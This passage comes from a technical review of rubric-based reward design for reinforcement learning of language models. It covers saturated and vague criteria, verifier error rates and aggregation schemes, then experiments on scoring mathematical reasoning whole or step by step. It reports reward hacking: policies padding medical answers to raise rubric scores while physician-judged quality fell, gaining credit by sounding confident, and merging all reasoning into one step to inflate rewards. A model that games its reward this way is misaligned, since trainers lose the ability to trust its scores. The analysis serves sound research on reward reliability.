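Shen and colleagues also derive weights that are lower for correlated criteria. Under their formula, two criteria whose verdicts almost always agree each get about 0.71 of the weight of an independent one. Together they count as much as about 1.41 independent criteria instead of 2, so the formula only partly removes the double counting. The correlations are also hard to estimate from a small set of responses.

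### Saturated criteria

Removing A from the worked example changes the scores to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, but the advantages stay at +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *RuACT* (2026) points out that a criterion with the same verdict for every rollout adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting the mean removes it. The criterion's weight also enlarges the score's denominator, which shrinks all differences between rollouts by the same factor, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. Changing the weight therefore doesn't affect the advantages. The same is true for a criterion that no rollout meets.

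*RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with eight rollouts per question, and counted the criteria that did not distinguish between rollouts. Every rollout met the criterion in 35.69% of the 122,768 question-criterion pairs, and none did in 25.19%. More than 60% of the criteria the verifier checked therefore had no effect on the update.

A saturated criterion does matter if the trainer adds the rubric score to another reward before normalising. Jia and colleagues do this by taking a weighted average of rubric and outcome rewards. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also adds a rubric score to a second reward, which measures how many questions a small model can answer from the response.

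Suppose another fraction problem produces the same verdicts on A, B and D, but only rollouts 2 and 4 have the right answer. The trainer adds an outcome reward of 1 or 0 to the rubric score.

| Rollout | Answer | Total with B and D | Advantage | Total with A, B and D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | right | 1.5 | +1.41 | 1.67 | +1.34 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.5 | −1.41 | 0.67 | −1.34 |
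| 4 | right | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | +0.45 |

Rollout 4 reached the right answer through an invalid cancellation and did not check it. Without A, its failures on the rubric exactly offset its right answer. With A, the rubric scores run from 0.33 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. This cuts the rubric's influence by a third, even though the trainer has not changed the stated balance between rubric and outcome, and the update now reinforces rollout 4 despite its unsound reasoning. If 61% of a rubric's weight lay on criteria that gave every rollout the same verdict, close to the share that *RuACT* counted, the rubric would have 39% of its intended influence. That influence would shrink further during training as more criteria saturated.

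Normalising the two rewards separately before adding them would prevent this, since the saturated criterion would cancel first, but it would make the amplification of small verifier errors worse. Suppose that eight rollouts deserve the same rubric score and the verifier wrongly marks one criterion as unmet in one of them. The misjudged rollout then has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and the others have about +0.38. The size of the drop in the score doesn't matter, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which comes entirely from the error. An Optional criterion of weight 0.3 therefore produces the same −2.65 as an Essential one. An overall rating has the same weakness if seven rollouts get an 8 and one gets a 7.

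The reverse error is equally damaging. If no rollout meets a criterion and the verifier wrongly credits one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Even rare errors can affect many groups. If all eight rollouts meet all five criteria, the verifier gives 40 verdicts per group. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the time and its errors are independent, 33% of groups have at least one wrong verdict.

An error does less harm when real differences between rollouts dominate the reward. If four of the eight rollouts have right answers and the trainer adds the outcome reward before normalising, one wrong verdict on a rubric of five criteria changes that rollout's advantage by only about 0.3. Not dividing by the standard deviation would also make the penalty proportional to the criterion's weight, but easy and hard problems would no longer share a common scale.

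A trainer could try to make a saturated criterion useful again by splitting it into narrower ones. *RuACT* reports that, for 71% of saturated criteria, a separate model identified differences in quality among the eight medical responses. *RuACT* therefore has a model propose narrower criteria, keeps those on which the current rollouts differ, and divides the original criterion's weight among them. On fresh rollouts, the share of response pairs with different rewards rose from 65.9% to 88.9%, and agreement with independent judgements of quality rose from 57.7% to 60.8%.

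But more contrast does not always improve agreement. When the researchers shuffled the new criteria so that they no longer matched, even more pairs had different rewards (90.4%), but agreement fell to 53.6%, below where it started. Training with the matched criteria raised the average over four benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 45.0% to 47.0% for a smaller one. These gains are modest and concern answers to medical and scientific questions.

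### Vague criteria

Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met. Loose wording makes this kind of error more likely. A remark about regional differences arguably satisfies "considers the patient's location", but not "asks for the patient's location".

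The effect on the score depends on two error rates. Let t be 1 if a rollout truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Let f be the rate at which the verifier credits unmet criteria, and n the rate at which it misses met ones. The expected verdict is f when t = 0 and 1 − n when t = 1, which gives

expected verdict = f + (1 − f − n)t

Suppose a grader passes an unmet criterion with probability f = 0.3 and fails a met one with probability n = 0.1. An unmet criterion then earns 0.3 on average and a met one 0.9, so the reward for meeting it shrinks from 1 to 0.6. When f + n = 1, the verdict carries no information about whether the criterion was met. When f + n exceeds 1, the policy earns more by not meeting it.

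Like a paraphrase, this shrinkage changes the balance of the rubric. An Essential criterion of weight 1.0 with these error rates counts for 0.6, less than an Important criterion of weight 0.7 that the verifier judges perfectly. If every criterion shrank by the same factor, normalisation would cancel the change in scale, but the random errors would remain. Given one rollout that meets the criterion and one that doesn't, the verifier ranks them correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, ranks them the wrong way round with probability 0.03, and otherwise ties them. Averaging several verdicts on each rollout would keep the expected difference at 0.6 and reduce the noise around it, but only if the errors vary from run to run. It wouldn't correct errors that recur because the wording leads the verifier to misread a particular rollout the same way each time.

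The derivation also assumes that f is the same for every rollout. Suppose instead that the verifier credits an unmet criterion 60% of the time when the reasoning sounds confident and 10% of the time when it sounds tentative. A policy that fails the criterion can then gain 0.5 on average by sounding confident instead of tentative. If it already sounds confident, meeting the criterion would add at most 0.4, and that much only if the verifier always credits a met criterion.

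Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests how large f can be. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and removed either the content that a criterion required or, as a control, only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the responses missing the required content and 93.1% of the controls, while GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8% and 95.0%. The difference between the two rates estimates 1 − f − n, so the signal had shrunk to about 0.11 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 with GPT-5.4-mini. These figures probably understate the signal on ordinary responses, because a verifier had already credited every response in the test.

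Vague criteria can also defeat methods that adjust weights automatically. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), one such method, POW3R, increases the weight of criteria whose verdicts differ between rollouts, and another, DIVA, weights criteria by the variance of their scores. If every rollout meets a clear criterion and the verifier marks it correctly, its verdicts have no variance. But if the verifier wrongly marks a vague criterion as unmet 10% of the time, its verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 even though every rollout meets it. A method that cannot tell real differences between rollouts from verifier errors will move weight towards the vague criterion.

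### Changing how criteria combine

The worked examples are arithmetic, so they hold for any group of rollouts with the stated verdicts, regardless of the text or which model wrote it. Only training experiments can show how often such groups arise, whether the distortions average out over thousands of updates, and whether a policy learns to exploit them.

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this weakness by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with explicit aggregation. The model's score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-agreed criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has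 a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

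They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined the verdicts. Having the verifier score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost points on the physicians' criteria, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding in favour of implicit aggregation. Sorting the criteria into a few groups, and crediting a group only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the lost points. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description with a condition that voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 on HealthBench's own criteria and 36.8 on the physicians', still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the latter.

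Grouping criteria gives the policy less credit for isolated fragments and more for completing a group, because the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether the others are met. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, with independent verdicts. If the policy meets each of the other two half the time, a given improvement on the third is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times its value in a plain sum. If the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement is worth 2.43 times its plain-sum value.

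This treatment seems to suit mathematical arguments, since one invalid step can void the whole argument. But the experiment graded clinical answers, and the results varied by subject. Changing the aggregation also affected the results in dialogue but only partly explained those in science. In writing and dialogue, two verifiers that used no rubric preferred the policy trained on the plain sum to the untrained model.

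Grouping doesn't repair bad criteria either. In ProRubric's formula, a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. If A and B form one group and D another, the first group has twice the weight of the second, and the scores become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A saturated criterion cancels out of a plain sum, but here it has the same effect as a paraphrase. Verifier errors also accumulate if the trainer multiplies separate verdicts. With n = 0.1 and five criteria, a rollout that meets all five gets credit only 59% of the time. ProRubric avoids the multiplication by asking for one verdict per group.

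*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate instead. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them, and otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. This stops a response from making up for an essential failure by meeting easy criteria. But on a hard problem, every rollout in a group may fail the gate, in which case the policy learns nothing from that group. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a less drastic approach and adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on.

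Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, and a small network predicts both from the text. The reward is the level of quality that best explains all the verdicts together, so it can differ between rollouts that meet the same number of criteria, such as rollouts 2 and 3 when the rubric contains only B and D. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of criteria met across four datasets was 1.7 points higher than with the weighted sum, in one training run for each method. The model assumes that verdicts on different criteria are independent for responses of the same quality. Paraphrases such as B and C violate this assumption, but the model still treats them as independent evidence.

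## Experiment: scoring a whole solution

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026; first released as a preprint in October 2025), Yuan, Mang and colleagues use implicit aggregation, meaning that their verifier gives a whole mathematical solution one score from 0 to 10, based on a rubric for that problem. The verifier grades everything the model writes on the way to its answer, including false starts. They trained two copies of a small model, one on this score and one on final answers alone, and then checked solutions from both for sound reasoning.

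### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Yuan and colleagues collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from the policy trained on final answers, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base. The problems came from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American competition), MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to a right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions, sorted those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning by type, and wrote an explanation where no type fitted. The final list has six types.

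| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero; the solution is *x* = 2, so no harm results | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is always even | 21 |
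| Miracle steps | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after several confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle with the largest area happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is another numerical coincidence. A single solution can combine several types of error. In a problem about two unknown functions, the policy failed twice and then gave the correct f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, which is a miracle step. It generalized the result to every n after checking only n = 1. It then computed f²(n) as n² instead of n, but this error did not affect the answer.

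The types differ in severity. One more line would fix a solution that divides by *x* without ruling out zero, but a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported. Unsound reasoning was more common on harder problems. In a sample of solutions with correct answers from both policies, the annotators found 14% unsound on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Yuan and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small policy had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning, and had four larger models write one solution to each. Among the solutions that reached the correct answer, the annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had trouble assessing o4-mini because it skipped many steps. The models date from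 2025, and the rates don't carry over to ordinary problems because the selection favoured problems with tempting shortcuts.

### Recalling the answer

A policy might produce a miracle step because it has memorized the answer from its training data but cannot reconstruct an argument for it. To test this, Yuan and colleagues made the policy answer without reasoning. They generated 64 candidate answers for each problem with beam search, which extends many possible answers in parallel and keeps the most probable. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other types of unsound solution. Across all problems, the rate ranged from 33% to 73%, depending on the benchmark.

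The difference is in the direction that memorisation predicts, but the sample is small. With 21 miracle-step solutions, 20 percentage points is about four solutions. A right answer among 64 candidates also need not come from memory, since a rough sense of its size may be enough when the answer is a small whole number. Yuan and colleagues use the more cautious term "answer-recall shortcuts" in the published abstract, with memorisation as one possibility. They also accept that the link to memorisation is indirect without full records of the training data.

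### Building the scorer

Yuan and colleagues built their reward model in three stages:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem.
2. Gemini scored sample solutions against these rubrics. The solutions came from the baseline policy and from Gemini itself, which supplied more of the good ones.
3. A second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to read a problem, its rubric and a solution, write an analysis, and reproduce Gemini's score.

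The rubric instructions targeted the flaws in the table. Each rubric had to require explicit checks of constraints, enough evidence for any general claim rather than just a few cases, and a stated link from each step to the next. It also had to accept any valid method, so Gemini could not write separate criteria for particular approaches. To prevent vague criteria, the prompt banned words such as "accuracy" and "rigor" and required observable actions, like "Correctly writes the distance formula".

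The prompt included an example rubric for proving that four given points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the properties the strategy needs, and 3 for connecting those properties to the conclusion. A solution that proves only that the four sides are equal earns only partial credit, because the shape might be a rhombus without right angles. The points for stating a strategy and a conclusion look likely to saturate, since a policy can learn to write both sentences for almost any problem.

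Yuan and colleagues dropped every problem for which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference answer, which left about 9,000 of 10,000. They also sampled the scored solutions so that high and low scores were both well represented. The small model first imitated Gemini's gradings and then practised by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

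A prediction of 7 when Gemini gave 9 earns 0.8. This second phase made the scorer more accurate and more consistent over repeated runs.

They then compared three ways of detecting solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. They measured each by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged solutions that are unsound and the share of unsound solutions that are flagged. The rubric scorer, which flagged any solution scoring below 10, reached 0.693. An existing process reward model reached about 0.38. Qwen3-4B, prompted with the six types but no problem-specific criteria, reached about 0.55. Unlike Qwen3-4B, the rubric scorer had problem-specific criteria and was trained on Gemini's scores, and the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

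The score is also informative between the extremes. The share of unsound solutions fell from 98.2% among those scored 0 to 17.6% among those scored 10. Training on the score does not penalize the flaws that remain in solutions with full marks.

### Training on the score

Both policies started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained for 200 steps on the 9,000 problems from the Polaris dataset, with eight rollouts per problem of at most 4,096 tokens each. The baseline trained on an outcome reward alone, and the other policy trained on the scorer's mark divided by 10. All other settings were the same. The scorer's prompt contained no separate reference answer, so a solution with a wrong answer could earn partial credit. Lin and colleagues had found that credit for wrong answers did harm, but they rewarded mentioning names, which is much easier to fake than a derivation.

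Yuan and colleagues evaluated the policies by repeated sampling. Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled solutions has the right final answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that lucky guesses can inflate Pass@N when N is large, because one right answer is enough for full credit. Verified Pass@N counts a solution only if its final answer is right and a verifier, here Gemini-2.5-Pro, accepts its reasoning.

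 The CoT-Pass@K of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* is the same measure under another name, with this estimate for each problem:

1 − C(G − D, N) / C(G, N)

Here G is the number of sampled solutions, D is the number with both a right answer and accepted reasoning, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Yuan and colleagues draw 2N samples per problem. If they use the same formula, one accepted solution among 2,048 gives a problem a score of 0.5 at N = 1,024, and two give it 0.75.

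The table shows the results on AIME 2024 at N = 1,024. The standard figures follow from the gaps that Yuan and colleagues report.

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the verified score rose from the equivalent of 8 problems to about 19. The rubric-trained policy did better on both measures, at every N and on all four benchmarks. Two larger policies based on Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same trend.

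Much of the verified gain came with a gain in correct answers. Standard Pass@1024, which doesn't depend on a judge of reasoning, rose by 26 points. But AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a policy can also gain at N = 1,024 by guessing more widely. The narrower gap between the standard and verified scores is better evidence about reasoning, if Gemini's verdicts are right.

### Which flaws remained

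Gemini also sorted the solutions that had correct answers but unsound reasoning by type of error. Miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 under the outcome reward to 50 under the rubric reward. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions with more checking, which leave more room for small slips.

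One of their examples supports this. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The outcome-trained policy counted each of the three moves as a full application, so it undid the process only twice. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because applying the process twice returns any point to its starting position. The rubric-trained policy derived that property and used it to get its answer, then made an arithmetic slip while checking the result. Both solutions count as unsound, but only the rubric-trained policy's solution contains a valid argument for its answer.

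The counts by type omit every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Yuan and colleagues reason that the rubric reward could never have corrected these solutions. But the rubric-trained policy had learned to raise nearly the same score. If an unsound solution's score rises from 8 to 10 but its reasoning stays unsound, it drops out of the count. Some of the fall from 175 to 50 may therefore reflect higher scores rather than better reasoning.

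The annotators' own labels show a much smaller change. They checked correct solutions from both policies, drawn from the same four benchmarks.

| | Outcome-trained policy | Rubric-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions checked | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound according to annotators | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Unsound according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |
| Sound solutions that Gemini rejected | 41 of 251 | 52 of 304 |
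| Unsound solutions that Gemini accepted | 8 of 152 | 1 of 153 |

The number of sound solutions rose by a fifth, from 251 to 304, while the number of unsound ones stayed level. The difference between 38% and 33% is small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, the rubric reward produced more sound solutions mainly by producing more right answers, and a right answer was only slightly more likely to rest on sound reasoning. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the rubric-trained policy's solutions cover more problems (139 compared with 121) and the additional problems are probably harder.

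### One model as teacher and examiner

Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted the list of flaw types, wrote the criteria, supplied the scores and judged the trained policies. A policy that had learned Gemini's preferences might do well when Gemini judged it without reasoning any better.

The annotators' labels are the main evidence against this worry. Gemini's verdicts matched them on 88.1% of the solutions. It rejected sound solutions at almost the same rate for both policies, 16% for the outcome-trained policy and 17% for the rubric-trained policy, and it accepted more unsound solutions from the outcome-trained policy, so neither kind of error favours the rubric reward. The annotators were not fully independent of language models, because they could consult them while checking and worked from a list of types that Gemini had drafted.

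Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 unsound solutions, but it also rejected 93 sound ones, so about a quarter of its rejections were wrong. Yuan and colleagues report a precision of 98.1%, but they treat sound solutions as the positive class, so that figure measures the accuracy of Gemini's acceptances, not its rejections.

Even rare wrong acceptances matter at large N, because a problem counts as solved if just one solution is accepted. Gemini accepted 3% of unsound solutions. If its errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of accepting at least one of 23 solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, and a 95% chance with 100 such solutions. Verified Pass@N is therefore more trustworthy at small N than at 1,024.

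Other judges have done much worse at this task. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a program to insert errors into 720 correct solutions, then gave them to three open models but not to Gemini. Changing one number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to the acceptance rate, which stayed at 93% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 98% for Qwen3.6. Changing only the final answer cut the rate to 18% and 34%. It rose to 25% and 54% when the wrong answer also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning. These two judges mostly responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. The third, an 8-billion-parameter model that the creators of CoT-Pass@K had used, accepted 71% of solutions even when only the final answer was wrong.

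Gemini does far better when checked against the annotators, but the tests differ. Yuan and colleagues used naturally occurring flaws and described the six types of flaw in Gemini's prompt, while some of the inserted errors may have looked like harmless typing mistakes. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a measure based on a judge publish how the judge responds to inserted errors. They also found that the gap between the two measures depends on the policy. At 64 samples, the gap averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, so newer models may not show a gap as wide as the one on AIME.

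### The rubric or the teacher

Even an unbiased evaluation would not show what caused the improvement. The rubric-trained policy received graded scores and benefited from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics through both the criteria and the scores, while the baseline received only a binary reward for whether its answers were right. Isolating the rubric's effect would require a third policy, trained with a scorer that had learned from overall scores Gemini gave the same solutions without a rubric. The experiment has no such policy, so its results support the combination of rubric, teacher and graded score over an outcome reward, but not the rubric format in particular.

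Yuan and colleagues list dependence on strong external models as a limitation, because it restricts the method to problems that those models can handle. They also checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low. This shows that Gemini applied its rubrics faithfully, but it doesn't separate the value of the rubrics from that of Gemini's judgement. The teacher also had the flaws it was supposed to correct, since 8 of its 27 solutions were unsound.

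Studies of grading come closer to isolating the rubric's effect, because they can have the same model grade the same solutions with and without one. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), GPT-4o graded proofs by induction, and a seven-item rubric made its grades significantly more accurate on two of four questions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, using 48 solutions in which people had planted errors. It measured agreement with human grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting most. A reference solution and marking scheme raised agreement by an average of 0.06. Even with this help, no model reached 0.70, while two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

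GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, however, agreed less with the human grades when they had the reference solution and marking scheme, because they often failed to follow the solution and invented content. This is a concern for any method that uses a small scorer with a rubric, but training can change the result. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on solutions that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and graded, some with this material and some without. After training, the 9-billion-parameter model's agreement was 0.35 with the material and 0.07 without it, and the 27-billion-parameter model's was 0.47 with it and 0.06 without it.

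Small graders in that experiment thus gained little from a strong teacher's grades unless they also had something to grade against. This suggests that the rubrics did help Yuan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter scorer. But every marking scheme in the experiment came with a reference solution, which Yuan and colleagues' scorer lacked, and a full solution may help a small grader more than a list of criteria does. The closest evidence from training is Jia and colleagues' experiment on problems with pictures, where the policy did worse when the same verifier gave one overall score without checkpoints.

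## Experiment: scoring each step

A single score for a whole solution, like the one in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, gives every token the same advantage. If one step of a high-scoring solution is wrong, the update makes that step more probable along with the rest. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier attach each criterion to the step it concerns and applies the resulting reward or penalty only to that step's tokens.

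Xie and colleagues graded visible solutions. The policies were Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, which skips the hidden trace, and were prompted to number their steps under headings. The method needs those headings, which the researchers list as a limitation because free-form reasoning may have no clear steps.

### How often one reward misjudges a step

To measure the problem, they sampled 1,000 solutions from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and had a language model judge every step. The categories they report cover 997 of the solutions.

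| Solutions | Number | Steps | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, some step wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, all steps correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, some step wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

An outcome reward would reinforce the 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) that were wrong in solutions with right answers. It would also penalise the 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) that were correct in solutions with wrong answers.

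The second figure probably overstates the damage. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows validly from an earlier mistake counts as correct even though it cannot lead to the right answer. An outcome reward is also still higher on average for correct steps, because 49% of them were in solutions with right answers, compared with 18% of the wrong steps. The signal is noisy, and scoring each step could reduce the noise.

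### Criteria from right and wrong solutions

The criteria came from GPT-5. It wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted them by whether they reached the known answer. GPT-5 then read both groups, with their labels and the right answer, and wrote up to about eight criteria of these types:

- SUGGEST: a key step of the standard solution.
- PITFALL: a mistake to avoid.
- BONUS: an especially clever or efficient approach.

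One further line checks the final answer. The 16,560 rubrics average 4.6 SUGGEST criteria, 1.3 PITFALLs and 0.7 BONUSes.

Xie and colleagues call this contrastive distillation. Unlike the method of Jia and colleagues, it uses failed solutions as well as successful ones. Chen and colleagues describe two other systems, OpenRubrics and CDRRM, that derive criteria from the differences between better and worse responses.

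In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three SUGGEST criteria, for multiplying the equations, expanding the product correctly and subtracting 2. The PITFALL is leaving out the 2 in the expansion, and the BONUS is finding the value through the product without solving for x or y.

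Some criteria in this short list are redundant. The PITFALL restates the second SUGGEST as a negative, and a solution that meets all three SUGGEST criteria will normally earn the BONUS too. The list also favours one method. A student could eliminate y, solve 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0, find that xy is 5 ± 2√6, and add the reciprocal to get 10. That solution is valid but meets none of the SUGGEST or BONUS criteria.

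Another weakness is that the PITFALLs come from GPT-5's mistakes, and a much smaller model may make different ones. In a check of 100 solutions written during training, those with wrong answers triggered 24.2% of the PITFALLs in their rubrics, and those with right answers triggered 2.5%. The criteria therefore separate the two groups, but most failures happened in some other way.

### From verdicts to a reward for each step

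For each criterion, the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, returns a verdict and the number of the step that the criterion concerns. Each type has a fixed budget, which its criteria share equally:

- SUGGEST met: +0.8 / number of SUGGEST criteria
- PITFALL triggered: −1.0 / number of PITFALL criteria
- BONUS met: +1.0 / number of BONUS criteria

An unmet SUGGEST or BONUS, or a PITFALL that the solution avoids, adds zero. The step's raw score d is the sum of the amounts attached to it. The trainer then compares d with the scores for the same step number in the other rollouts:

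rubric term = (d − mean of d) / standard deviation of d

The mean and standard deviation cover only rollouts with at least one criterion attached to that step number. If there is just one such rollout, the rubric term is zero. Every token in the step receives

advantage = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r + rubric term

where r = 0.9 × (1 if the answer is right) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is right). Both formulas leave out a small constant in the divisor.

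Suppose four rollouts attempt the problem above in the right format, and all expand the product in step 2. Rollout 1 expands it correctly and answers 10. Rollout 2 leaves out the 2, later abandons that approach, solves for x and also answers 10. Rollouts 3 and 4 expand it correctly but then add 2 instead of subtracting it, and answer 14. The verifier attaches the second SUGGEST and the PITFALL to step 2. With three SUGGEST criteria, a correct expansion earns 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, and leaving out the 2 loses 1.0.

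| Rollout | Outcome term | Raw score of step 2 | Rubric term | Advantage of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.27 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

The raw scores have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so rollout 2 gets (−1.00 + 0.05)/0.55 = −1.73. Training now makes its faulty expansion less probable, even though its answer was right. Training also makes the correct expansions in rollouts 3 and 4 less probable, but the penalty is less than half what it would be under the outcome reward alone. The method therefore reduces the penalty on correct steps in failed solutions but doesn't always remove it.

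Dividing by the standard deviation makes the budgets matter less than they appear to. A PITFALL penalty of 0.1 instead of 1.0 would produce the same rubric terms here.

Normalising the two terms separately stops rubric scores from changing the outcome term. Xie and colleagues say that it also stops a rollout from raising its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, but the formula doesn't support a claim that strong. The rubric term has the same scale as the outcome term, and with the eight rollouts per problem used in training, either can reach √7, or about 2.65. A rollout that earns undeserved credit on a step can still gain a large advantage there.

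### Matching criteria to steps

The method depends on the verifier selecting the right step. To check this, two of the researchers independently judged 664 criteria from the 100 solutions. Their verdicts matched the verifier's on 89.3% of the criteria. When the researchers and the verifier both selected a step, they selected the same one 80.7% of the time, so about one in five of these attributions sent the reward to a step the researchers would not have chosen.

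Xie and colleagues suggest that normalisation partly averages out this noise. This can happen over many updates, but within one group normalisation can magnify a wrong attribution, as it does a wrong verdict. Suppose eight rollouts all expand the product correctly in step 2, but in one of them the verifier attaches the criterion to step 3. If that rollout has another criterion attached to step 2, even a PITFALL that it avoided, it stays in the comparison with a score of 0 while the others have 0.27. Its correct expansion then gets a rubric term of −2.65.

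Matching steps by number can also go wrong even when every attribution is right. One rollout may restate the problem in step 1 while another multiplies the equations, and the trainer compares the two steps as if they were attempts at the same thing. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing steps that follow similar evidence. They train models to answer medical questions by searching for sources, and each step consists of reasoning followed by a search or an answer.

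Missing steps are even harder to penalise. If a solution never expands the product, the verifier is instructed to return −1 for that criterion, meaning that no step is relevant. The formulas assign rewards only to numbered steps, so the omission apparently doesn't lower any step's score directly.

The policy can also exploit the step numbers. Without normalisation across rollouts, training collapsed, and the policy put its whole solution under the heading for step 1. In the example above, a correct three-step solution would have raw scores of about 0.27, 0.27 and 1.27 if the BONUS went to the last step, but if the policy wrote everything as one step, every token would receive the full 1.8. Criteria that every rollout met still added to the reward, because the group mean was not subtracted.

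Xie and colleagues say that normalisation prevents this by cancelling criteria that every rollout meets. But under their formula, if one rollout in eight merges its steps, its step 1 scores 1.8 while the others' step 1 scores 0.27, and the merged solution as a whole gets a rubric term of +2.65. The incentive to merge therefore remains until most rollouts do it. The full method still produced solutions in several steps, so merging did not become dominant during the 200 training steps.

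### Accuracy

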